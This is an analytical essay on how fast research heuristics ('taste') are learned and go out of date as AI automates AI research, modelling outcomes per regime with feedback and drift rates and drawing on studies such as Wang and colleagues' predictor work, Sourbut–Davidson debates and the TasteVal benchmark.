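# The ratio of feedback to drift in accelerated automated research

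## Research heuristics and why they expire

A research heuristic is a learned rule or intuition for predicting which research choices will work. Experimenters need heuristics because they can think of far more experiments than they can run. Someone who trains neural networks, for example, has heuristics about which settings to try first, which kinds of change usually help, and which early gains tend to vanish in a longer run. All of a researcher's or model's heuristics together are called research taste, which shows as skill at choosing experiments and reading their results.

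Research heuristics come from past experiments and go out of date when the field changes. How much researchers can learn depends on how fast experiments supply lessons relative to how fast those lessons go out of date. This ratio matters more now that AI companies hand a growing share of AI research to AI systems, because automation may increase both rates. More experiments give researchers more to learn from, but faster progress shortens the useful life of what they know.

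### A heuristic is a forecast

Dropout is a convenient example because published work covers both its time as standard practice and its decline. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a set of examples, and a large one can memorise the examples and then do badly on new ones. Dropout counters this by switching off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on exactly what its neighbours do. It worked well enough on enough networks to become routine.

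Written out in full, the rule is a forecast: add dropout to a network in training, and its score on unseen data will improve. Experiments taught researchers to expect that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put this kind of learning into notation. They store every experiment as a record of three things. The environment *E* covers the starting model, its data, the budget and the method of scoring. The intervention *a* is the change under test, and the gain *g* is how far that change moved the score relative to the unmodified starting point. A list of such records is a history *H*, and a predictor *M* uses it to guess the gain of a proposed change before anyone pays to run it:

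*ĝ = M(E, a, H)*

The guess is an estimate of the median gain, because two runs of the same change can give different results. "Use dropout" is a very crude *M* that depends only on *a* and returns a positive number. It ignores *E*, which is why it later failed.

Wang and colleagues used language models as *M*, which read the records as text. In five environments, they measured how well the predicted ranking of untried changes matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The score averaged 0.506 without records and 0.774 with them. Among 13 language models compared in one of the environments, the weakest with records (0.638) scored higher than the strongest without (0.621). Collecting the 2,653 records across nine environments took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 65 chip-hours per record.

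The predictor also gained its experience under fixed conditions. Every experiment in a given environment started from the same reference model, even after improvements had been found, so nothing the predictor learned became outdated. A real research programme instead builds each successful change into the next starting point.

An outcome is the evaluated result of one experiment, whether it succeeded or failed, and can guide the choice of the next. *MLE-World* (2026) used both failed and clean runs to train a predictor that estimates a machine-learning program's output without running it. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, which are the most important ones to screen out during a search.

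### How heuristics expire

The dropout rule expired because the scale of training changed. The evidence for it came from models trained for many epochs, or full passes over the same data, which gave them plenty of opportunity to memorise. Language models have so much text available that the computing budget runs out before the data does. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that developers typically train even the largest ones for about one epoch. With almost no repetition, there is little memorising for dropout to prevent, so it only hinders training.

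*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested keeping dropout at zero for the first epoch and raising it only as the data repeat. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this directly and found that models trained without dropout did better at predicting text, at grammar tests, and at answering questions after further training. Using dropout only early in training did not help either. By then, developers of very large models had mostly stopped using it. The rule that dropout helps still holds for a small dataset that a network sees many times, but most people now want to predict the results of training that passes over the data about once.

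Advice can also expire because everybody takes it. Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers at each training step. Wang and colleagues considered a Muon variant as a possible change to Nanochat, a compact recipe for training language models. A simple statistical predictor looked up the most similar changes in other recipes, found that most had helped, and forecast an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). The change actually made predictions worse by 0.036. Nanochat already used Muon, so its baseline included the improvement that other recipes gained by adopting it.

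A language model given only a description of the recipe, with no experimental records, forecast a loss of 0.035. In this case, knowing the current state of the recipe helped more than having many outcomes from recipes in a different state. Wang and colleagues compared recipes side by side and did not follow one over time, but a field that adopts Muon moves from the first situation to the second.

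Sometimes a heuristic expires because researchers move away from the method it applies to. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, and Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to testable problems with a practical use. The field's biggest bet had been sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at any moment. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda says they fell short of early expectations but still have some uses, while simple classifiers fitted to the same activity are surprisingly effective. A researcher's lessons from two years of tuning autoencoders may still be correct, but they now apply to fewer decisions.

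A research regime is a period during which the same heuristics keep predicting well. A change in the facts they predict can end a regime for some researchers. The feedback rate is the number of outcomes that a researcher, laboratory or field observes per unit of calendar time. The drift rate is how fast the facts that heuristics predict change over calendar time. Both rates vary within a field. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment's design was sound, but wait months to learn whether the project was worth starting, so they get far less feedback per year on their choice of projects than on their choice of experimental settings.

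### Taste as a stock that wears out

Oliver Sourbut has a simple model of how the two rates interact. In his essay on exploration, by which he means trying things to find out how the world works, he splits research output into three factors. Throughput is how many experiments one runs, modelling efficiency is how much generalisable insight one draws from each, and exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are. The factors roughly multiply. Twice the compute allows twice as many experiments, and twice the taste in choosing them yields a useful one twice as often. People often combine modelling efficiency and exploration quality as "sample efficiency", although a team can be good at interpreting results but poor at choosing experiments.

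Exploration quality depends on taste and planning, and Sourbut suspects that extra planning soon stops helping. Suppose a researcher plans by generating many ideas and keeping the best one, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 10 ideas is then on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before, and even these gains assume that the researcher can recognise the best idea on sight, which takes taste. Real deliberation may do better, because a researcher can refine an early idea instead of generating a new one.

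Wang and colleagues' results fit his suspicion, at least for prediction. In one environment, raising their predictor's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its ranking score from 0.609 to 0.648, while keeping the effort low and supplying experimental records increased it to 0.892.

Taste itself Sourbut treats as a stock, like the machinery on a firm's books. It builds up as people observe experiments, their own or (with losses) someone else's, and it depreciates. Researchers forget things and lose touch. In a fast field the larger loss comes from the movement of the frontier, since a heuristic generalises only so far from the experiments behind it. Sourbut describes this in words; the simplest equation that fits the description is the one economists use for capital. Let *T* be the stock of taste, *F* the number of experiments observed per month, *e* the taste gained from each, and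 *d* the rate at which the stock lapses:

*change in T per month = eF − dT*

The stock settles where gains and losses balance, at *T\* = eF/d*. A laboratory that observes 100 experiments a month (*F*), gains one unit from each (*e*) and loses a tenth of its stock every month (*d*) levels off at 1,000 units. The level rises only if the laboratory observes more experiments, learns more from each one, or the field slows down.

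An AI system could start with a large stock of knowledge by absorbing every textbook, lab notebook and expert interview. Sourbut thinks this would help, but only to a limited extent, though he says he does not know how limited. Under the equation, at a loss rate of a tenth per month, half of that initial stock is gone in about seven months. At ten times that rate, half is gone in about three weeks, and from then on the system increasingly depends on the knowledge its current experiments can sustain.

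Some automated systems already add new experimental results to their records as they run. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one language model proposes changes and a second predicts their results from experimental records. The system then adds the outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to the records, which makes the predictions more accurate for the kind of proposal the first model is currently making.

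### What automated research does today

AI agents, language models that write and run code through many steps on their own, now do much of the hands-on work at the largest AI companies. In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases from a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. Since January, agent use had grown in every kind of research activity and researchers were each running more experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided what to scale up.

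OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates by task. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of this rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgement and experiment planning among the remaining weaknesses.

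It is less clear whether people or AI come up with the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas.

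All of this is a company's account of its own tools. Outside the company, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which staff at 35 laboratories chose topics, hardware and budgets and left the rest to agents. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

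So far, then, automation has gone furthest in the work that produces outcomes, and people keep most of the work that depends on taste.

### Ten times faster, with ten times the experiments

Faster research raises both *F* and *d*. In the example above, if the number of experiments and the rate of loss both increase tenfold, the laboratory still has 1,000 units of taste. The number of outcomes in a regime, which is the feedback rate multiplied by the regime's length, also stays the same.

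In an online debate, Sourbut argued that research taste at the frontier requires direct or indirect contact with experiments there, and that more data alone is not enough. The other debater agreed that such experience should count for more, but was optimistic that AI systems would get plenty of it. If moving the frontier one step takes 1,000 experiments, the debater argued, a human expert might see ten of them, while an AI system whose copies share what they learn would see all 1,000. Sourbut agreed, but added that people also learn from each other's experiments, though some knowledge is lost along the way, and that colleagues in the same laboratory probably pass on quite a lot.

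Both calculations assume that a field changing ten times faster also runs ten times as many experiments. Its heuristics would last a tenth as long, but it would still run the same number of experiments within each heuristic's lifetime. Ideas for experiments can certainly multiply that fast. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that agents already propose experiments faster than anyone can run them, because running them takes chips and time.

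## Measuring a heuristic's life in outcomes rather than months

If a laboratory observes 50 outcomes a month and its heuristics keep working for 24 months, it has 1,200 outcomes to learn from before those heuristics expire. This number is the outcomes per regime, *N*. It equals the feedback rate *F* multiplied by the length of the regime *L*:

*N = F × L*

*F* counts outcomes per month and *L* counts months, so the months cancel and *N* is a plain count. Now suppose AI multiplies the feedback rate by a factor *a* and the drift rate by a factor *s*. A field that changes *s* times as fast gets through each regime in 1/*s* of the time, which gives

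*new N = aF × L/s = (a/s) × N*

Only the ratio *a/s* affects the result. If the laboratory's field starts to change six times as fast, its regimes shrink from 24 months to four, and what it can learn in each depends on how far feedback keeps up:

| Feedback speeds up by | Outcomes per month | Length of regime | Outcomes per regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 50 | 24 months | 1,200 |
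| 3 times | 150 | 4 months | 600 |
| 6 times | 300 | 4 months | 1,200 |
| 12 times | 600 | 4 months | 2,400 |

Monthly figures alone can mislead here. A laboratory that triples its experiments appears to be learning faster, but each of its heuristics now goes out of date with half as much evidence behind it.

Many fields change gradually, so no particular date marks the end of a regime. For these fields, the inverse ratio, drift per outcome, is easier to use. It is the drift rate divided by the feedback rate. A laboratory that observes 100 outcomes a month and loses 10% of its taste each month loses 0.1% of it per outcome.

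### The rescaling argument

The middle case in the table, where feedback and change both speed up six times, suggests that acceleration may do no harm to research taste at all. The argument has three parts:

1. A learner improves with the number of outcomes it observes, not with the number of months that pass.
2. Acceleration multiplies outcomes and changes by the same factor.
3. So each regime teaches as much as it did before, and heuristics are as good as they were.

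The equation for the stock of taste makes the argument exact. Dividing the monthly change, *eF − dT*, by the number of outcomes *F* gives the change per outcome:

*change in T per outcome = e − (d/F) × T*

Calendar time now enters the equation only through *d/F*, the drift per outcome, so multiplying both *F* and *d* by ten changes nothing. With 100 outcomes and a tenth of the stock lapsing each month, a newcomer who starts with no taste gets halfway to the final level after about 690 outcomes, or seven months. If both rates are ten times higher, it still takes about 690 outcomes, but they arrive in three weeks.

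That follows from the equation, so any weakness must lie in what the equation leaves out.

### Learning by the count and learning by the calendar

Economists have long argued over whether technologies improve with practice or with time. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while under a generalised Moore's law it falls by a fixed percentage each year. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that compared the two laws across 62 technologies. Wright's law did slightly better, but both fitted well because production usually grows exponentially. When cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with each doubling also falls steadily by the year, so the two laws are hard to tell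 apart in the data.

Another commenter tried the comparison on computer chips up to 2010 and found that years fit the data slightly better than cumulative investment did. One suggested explanation was that some progress, within the industry or in the rest of the world, has to happen in sequence however much anyone spends.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, is closer to AI research. According to a third commenter, speed improves as a power law in the number of tries, not in calendar time. Records had become about 25 times faster in under two years, though the gains may be slowing. The 58 data points are all records, so they probably leave out failed attempts. All these cases also measure product quality, which people can improve by trying more things without getting better at choosing what to try. The cases give moderate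 support to the claim that learning follows outcomes.

Some parts of learning do depend on calendar time. People can study only so many results, and 300 outcomes a month is about 14 every working day. AI systems can read far more, but a lesson may still take a while to reach the system that chooses the next experiment. Suppose it takes two months, because developers have to collect results and retrain a model. In a 24-month regime, 1,100 of the 1,200 outcomes arrive in time to guide a later choice. In a four-month regime at six times the speed, only 600 of the 1,200 do, so half the evidence comes too late even though the ratio *a/s* is 1. Shorter delays would shrink this loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, thinks that frequent updates to a model's weights, together with very large stores of notes, might make up for current models'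 inability to learn continually.

Forgetting also depends on calendar time, so acceleration helps here. Sourbut's *You can't skip exploration* notes that people lose taste as they age or get distracted. Faster research doesn't speed up that loss. If a laboratory loses 8% of its taste each month because the frontier moves and 2% because people forget, then at ten times the pace the monthly losses are 80% and 2%. With ten times as many outcomes to learn from, its taste levels off about 22% higher than before.

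### Whether outcomes and changes speed up together

We can expect feedback and change to rise by similar factors because experiments are much of what moves the frontier. If every step forward takes 1,000 experiments, then a heuristic that lasts for three steps covers 3,000 outcomes, whether those steps take three years or three weeks. A laboratory that can't run more experiments also can't advance its field faster, so its heuristics last longer.

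The number of experiments per step need not stay fixed, however. In the AI Futures model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and software improves in proportion to that effort but gets harder to improve as it advances:

*growth rate of software efficiency = (taste × throughput) / difficulty*

Take this growth rate as a rough stand-in for the drift rate, and throughput as the feedback rate. Then outcomes per regime are proportional to

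*throughput ÷ (taste × throughput / difficulty) = difficulty / taste*

Running more experiments does not change the ratio, because it speeds up feedback and drift equally. Better taste lowers the ratio, because a laboratory that picks experiments twice as well makes the same progress with half as many. Harder problems raise it, because each advance takes more attempts. If taste doubles while difficulty rises by half, 1,200 outcomes per regime become 900. Each better-chosen experiment should also teach more, which partly offsets the loss of outcomes.

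Frontier models also improve because companies buy more chips, and new data centres take time to build however fast research goes. If half of a field's change comes from growing hardware and half from research, and AI makes research six times faster, the field changes only 3.5 times as fast. Outcomes arrive six times as fast, so the laboratory goes from 1,200 outcomes per regime to about 2,060. Discoveries made elsewhere have the opposite effect. When a competitor publishes a better method, the laboratory has to revise its heuristics without having run the experiments behind it.

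Experiments may also have to run one after another. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, asks whether a shortage of chips would stop AI from improving its own software ever faster. In the comments, Davidson considered a limit that more chips would not remove. If experiments must run in series and each takes some minimum time, the number that fit in a day becomes the constraint. He sketched a formula in which progress grows with the logarithm of labour and experiments combined, so that beyond some point more of both adds little. He did not accept the formula as it stood, because it implies that other sciences would have reached a point where more research was useless, and none has, but he expected the limit to apply to some extent. Kokotajlo also lists serial speed among the parts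 of the AI Futures model that need more thought.

Two regimes with the same total number of outcomes can give a laboratory different numbers of chances to learn from them. If one round of experiments takes a month, a 24-month regime with 50 outcomes per round and a four-month regime with 300 per round both produce 1,200 outcomes. But the laboratory can revise its approach 23 times before the last round in the longer regime, and only three times in the shorter one.

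Feedback also speeds up by different amounts for different lessons. A near-frontier experiment is one close in size to the largest current training runs; Davidson gives 1% of such a run as an example. He guesses that the number of these experiments a laboratory can run has fallen a little over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Meanwhile, more efficient algorithms have reduced the computing needed to get the same result from a small experiment. A heuristic about small models may therefore have *a/s* above 1 while a heuristic about very large ones, in the same laboratory and the same month, has it well below 1. A single ratio for a whole field averages over these differences.

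### How many outcomes reach one learner

So far *N* has been the number of outcomes in a whole laboratory or field, but usually no single learner sees them all. A learner that sees a share *q* of them has *q × N* outcomes to learn from, and *q* differs greatly between people and AI systems.

This share was the main disagreement between Sourbut and Davidson when they debated frontier experience in the comments on Davidson's note. Sourbut first objected that skill takes experience, which comes from interacting with the world or from existing data. He thought an AI that suddenly became very fast and very good at learning would start out no better than a human expert where data are abundant, and at the level of a novice where they are not. Davidson agreed that AI would be weakest where it had least experience, but suggested that it needs experience only of AI research to speed up AI research.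 For fields such as chemistry, where data are harder to get, Sourbut listed other sources of experience: interviews with experts, robots, and people with headsets acting as an AI's hands. Davidson thought these would give an AI more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime, so he did not expect long delays.

Sourbut replied that more data need not mean more contact with frontier experiments, and he thought this might be the crux. Davidson accepted the point but said it also applies to human experts, who have much less frontier experience than total experience. He therefore gave the example of an expert who sees ten of the 1,000 experiments behind a step and an AI that sees them all.

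That is a hundredfold advantage, but it shrinks the better colleagues pass on their lessons, and Sourbut thought they probably do this quite well. If an expert learns a tenth as much from a colleague's experiment as from their own, the ten they ran and the 990 they heard about are worth 109 of their own, and the AI's advantage falls to about nine times. If the expert learns half as much, the total is 505 and the advantage is about two times.

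The AI may also learn less from each outcome than a person does. Kokotajlo thinks that learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents might compensate for this, and Davidson's figures give some idea of the amounts involved. If an AI needs ten outcomes to learn what a person learns from one, its 1,000 outcomes teach it as much as 100 would teach a person. That is slightly fewer than the 109 of an expert who learns a tenth as much from each colleague's experiment as from their own. However, Sourbut expects AI to have advantages here, because instances can share observations directly, while people have to put their experience into words and lose much of it.

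By the end of the exchange, Sourbut thought the two of them had basically the same model with somewhat different numbers. He still distinguished two ways for an AI to get taste. It can extract taste from existing records, which is quick but probably leaves it below the frontier, because the field has moved on since the records were made. Or it can run experiments and observe the results, which is slower to set up but doesn't have that limit. He was unsure whether an AI could exceed the best human taste within a year in most fields, but thought it more plausible in fields like software, where experiments run entirely on computers.

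### Pooling raises the level once

Davidson's example compares an AI with a person at the same step of the frontier. Whether an AI in a fast-moving field gets more outcomes per regime than an AI in a slow one depends only on *a/s*, because both AIs see every experiment. The hundredfold advantage doesn't affect that comparison.

Pooling can raise *q* only until the learner sees every outcome, when *q* reaches 1. The learner stays better supplied with outcomes than before, but the gain comes only once. The ratio *a/s* has no such limit, because feedback can keep outgrowing change for as long as someone can pay for the experiments.

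An AI that sees every experiment can still end up with less to learn from than a human expert had before the field sped up. Suppose an AI that sees all 1,000 experiments per step replaces the expert whose experience is worth 109. If the field then speeds up repeatedly, and change accelerates twice as much as feedback each time, the AI's experiments per step fall to 500, then 250, then 125. The fourth halving leaves about 63, fewer than the expert's original 109. The AI may still know more than a person working alongside it, whose experiments per step have also halved four times.

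Full pooling is also harder to reach than the example implies. Competing companies keep their results to themselves, and one commenter on Davidson's note said that far less information passes between organisations than within them. If five equally large companies split the 1,000 experiments behind a step and share no results, each company's AI sees the outcomes of only 200. Its heuristics still expire at the pace set by all 1,000, because all of them help move the frontier.

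Even inside one company, copies of a model don't automatically learn from each other. Someone has to record each outcome, and the model has to read the records or train on them. Wang and colleagues' predictor worked this way, using records of every experiment in an environment, all written in one format. If an agent tries something, sees it fail and ends its session without leaving a note, the company has run one more experiment, but no copy's research taste improves.

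### Whether more experiments make taste grow faster

A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste should now develop faster, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has removed the work of programming experiments, so researchers can run many more of them and get faster feedback. The reader asked whether the model captured this effect or made taste depend only on effective compute.

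In another commenter's summary of the model, an AI's taste rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Human taste has a fixed spread, in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. Extra experiments therefore improve taste only indirectly, by making software more efficient, which raises effective compute and with it the taste of AI systems. The summary has no term for a researcher learning from more results or for taste going out of date. Sourbut similarly complained that AI Futures seemed to treat taste as a general competence, when it comes from observing experiments.

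In the stock equation, the effect of more feedback on taste depends on what happens to the drift rate. Suppose a newcomer with no taste joins a laboratory that now observes 1,000 outcomes a month instead of 100. If the field still changes at its old pace, so that a tenth of the stock of taste lapses each month, the newcomer's taste climbs towards 10,000 units, ten times the old ceiling. If the field also changes ten times as fast, the newcomer's taste climbs towards the old ceiling of 1,000.

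In the first week the newcomer has nearly the same number of units in both fields, a little over 200. After a month the totals are about 950 in the steady field and 630 in the fast one, and after a year they are about 7,000 and 1,000. A laboratory that has just adopted coding agents would see its researchers improve quickly either way, and would need some months to find out which field it was in.

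## What brings a research regime to an end

If a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments, its field may stay steady or change quickly, depending on what makes its heuristics stop working. Internal drift comes from the laboratory's own experiments. A run turns up a better method, the method becomes the new starting point, and heuristics that fitted the old one no longer predict well. External drift comes from everything else, such as larger data centres, rivals' discoveries, new data or new tools. Running more experiments speeds up internal drift but mostly does not affect external drift.

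### Experiments that overturn their own rules

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's accuracy to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used to train it. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a set of these curves and recommended that developers with more computing power use most of the increase to train a larger model and little of it to train on more text. Their fit implied that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. By the end of 2021, several developers had models with well over 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

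In March 2022, DeepMind published results from more than 400 training runs that varied both model size and the amount of training text. From these runs, it estimated that the two should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computing power as it had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

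Developers moved to smaller models trained on more text, so lessons from large, briefly trained models applied to fewer of the systems people worked on. The facts of training had not changed, since the 2020 rule was inaccurate from the start.

For DeepMind this was internal drift, because its own runs ended the regime. The change came from outside for every other laboratory, which had to drop its old rule for dividing a budget because of 400 runs that were not in its own records. Whether drift is internal therefore depends on whose experiments one counts, and for the field as a whole nearly every discovery is internal.

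### Changes that arrive from elsewhere

Most laboratories also learned about reasoning models from outside. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI gave few details, but rivals could see that the approach worked, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. Researchers with years of experience in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, now had to decide how many chips to move to reinforcement learning, which they knew much less about.

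In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considers the scale-up of reinforcement learning a very plausible reason why AI systems have been improving faster at long coding tasks since 2024. He expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used in training. A commenter passed on an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. This was inexpensive only because they started from almost nothing, and another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

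The boost had not visibly faded by August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put current growth on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, at 15 points a year, the same rate the commenter had quoted for the period since 2024.

New tools can also end a regime. Another commenter ran a statistical test on the NanoGPT speedrun records and found a break in November 2024, when entrants adopted FlexAttention and record times dropped. FlexAttention is a feature of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and PyTorch's developers wrote it for general use. Only 12 of the 58 records came before the break.

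People in the field sometimes disagree about whether a regime has ended. One commenter held that progress from larger pretraining runs had slowed massively since GPT-4.5, the very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Another replied that GPT-4.5 had looked weak only because people compared it with o3, a reasoning model, and because OpenAI had increased the computing power tenfold when a hundredfold increase was due. A researcher who believed the first commenter would drop heuristics that the second commenter would keep using.

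### A model with two causes of expiry

A small model shows how internal and external drift combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A laboratory observes *f* outcomes a month. Outside causes end regimes at a rate of *u* per month, and each outcome has a chance *e* of ending the regime itself. (In the equation for the stock of taste, *e* stood for the taste gained from each experiment. Here it is a probability.)

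In any month, the laboratory's own outcomes end the regime with a chance of about *e* × *f*, and outside causes end it with a chance of about *u*. An event with a one-in-24 chance each month takes 24 months to arrive on average, so the average regime lasts 1/(*u* + *ef*) months. Multiplying by the outcomes per month gives

*outcomes per regime = f / (u + ef)*

If *f* = 50, *u* = 1/48 and *e* = 1/2,400, outside causes alone would end a regime every 48 months on average. The laboratory's 50 monthly outcomes, each with a 1 in 2,400 chance of ending the regime, would by themselves also end one every 48 months. Together they would end one every 24 months, after 1,200 outcomes.

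| Change from the starting case | Outcomes per month | Length of regime | Outcomes per regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 24 months | 1,200 |
| Feedback 6 times | 300 | 6.9 months | 2,060 |
| Outside change 6 times | 50 | 6.9 months | 340 |
| Feedback and outside change 6 times | 300 | 4 months | 1,200 |
| Chance *e* 3 times | 50 | 12 months | 600 |
| Feedback 6 times and *e* 3 times | 300 | 2.5 months | 760 |

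Six times the feedback does not produce six times the outcomes per regime, or even twice as many, because the extra experiments also end regimes sooner. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *f* shows where the gains stop:

*outcomes per regime = 1 / (e + u/f)*

The denominator is the model's drift per outcome. More experiments shrink *u/f* towards zero but do not change *e*, so outcomes per regime can approach 1/*e* but never exceed it. Here that limit is 2,400, and a hundred times the feedback gives about 2,380. If one experiment in 2,400 overturns the rules, a laboratory gets about 2,400 experiments out of each set of rules, whether it runs them in four years or in a week.

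A laboratory can make up for faster outside change by running more experiments, as in the case where both rates rise sixfold. A higher *e* is harder to offset, because once *e* has tripled, the ceiling is 800 and no number of experiments can restore the original 1,200.

In this model, a regime has the same chance of ending every month, so regimes vary a good deal in length. Half end within about 17 months, or about 830 outcomes. A constant *e* leaves out the gradual change that also occurs in real fields, and the long run of earlier results that a discovery may need.

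Whether a change counts towards *u* or *ef* depends on where the organisation's boundary lies. If all outside change came from one rival that ran the same number of experiments with the same success rate, *u* would be 1/48. If the two companies pooled their results, there would be no outside change, and they would have 100 outcomes a month over regimes of 24 months, or 2,400 outcomes per regime.

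*u* also does not always stay constant when *f* rises. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Burtsev models research groups in which an advance at one laboratory improves the tools of a second, which then makes its own advances, and some of the gain returns to the first. He shows that these exchanges can make progress self-sustaining across the field even when no single laboratory could sustain it alone. Some of the external drift that a laboratory experiences may therefore be a delayed effect of its own experiments.

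### Better experiments leave less data behind

Better taste raises *e* because it means choosing experiments that are more likely to move the field forward, and these are also more likely to end a regime. If a laboratory's experiments become three times as likely to overturn the current rules, its research advances faster, but it gets 600 outcomes from each regime instead of 1,200.

The lost outcomes may not matter much, since the laboratory should also learn more from better-chosen experiments. With half as many outcomes per regime, it would have to learn twice as much from each to make up for the loss. That is possible, but the most informative result, the one that ends the regime, is mainly informative about the next regime.

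The lost outcomes may also have been uninformative, since a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. If a laboratory skips half its experiments because it can foresee their results, and none of those results would have changed anything, then *f* halves and *e* doubles. The regime lasts just as long and yields fewer outcomes, but little information is lost.

Ideas becoming harder to find, by contrast, lowers *e*. In Burtsev's model, each gain in capability makes the next one harder because the field gets closer to the limit of its current approach. His worked scenarios assume that the progress from a given effort is proportional to the square of the distance left. Halfway to the limit, the same effort brings a quarter of the progress it brought at the start. If *e* also falls to a quarter, the laboratory with 50 outcomes a month has regimes that last 38 months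 and produce 1,920 outcomes each.

A new architecture or scientific advance can move the limit further out, which makes progress easy again and raises *e* again. On this view, a field would learn most per regime late in the life of an approach, when few experiments change anything, and least just after a breakthrough.

### TasteVal

Knowing how quickly AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments would help in judging whether *e* is rising. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this against human experts in *TasteVal* (October 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended tasks on problems such as selecting training text, fine-tuning models and predicting people's preferences. In each task, the researcher works on a fixed problem and tries to reach the best score they can.

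Two agents split the work, to separate taste from programming skill. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and sends back a report. The Researcher never sees the code. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours by the clock, whichever comes first.

Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, took the Researcher's role with the same budgets and Coder. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

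Taste here means compute efficiency. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert's efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Among the leading models at each date, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months up to December 2025 and every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The intervals are wide because results vary greatly between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

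Newer models reach a good answer much sooner than older ones did, but the quality of their final answers has kept improving at the same pace. Judged only by a model's last submission, regardless of how much computing it used, performance relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break.

These results bear on *e* only indirectly, because *e* is a chance per outcome and TasteVal measures chip-hours. A model can halve its chip-hours by choosing better experiments, which raises *e*, or shorter ones, which raises *f*. One of Jaffe and Sherburn's own checks shows that the number of outcomes can change a lot while compute efficiency stays about the same. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of using the separate Coder, its multiplier was 0.80 rather than 0.84, a difference well within the noise. But it carried out about three times as many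 training runs and scored its work about half as often, so its number of outcomes rose or fell depending on which of these counts as an outcome.

They also built the tasks for quick feedback. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, needs only one chip and has little noise. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models lost a similar proportion, so the trend might hold in messier research even if the multipliers are lower. The benchmark does not test the choice of problem, which in frontier research may do more to end a regime than any single experiment.

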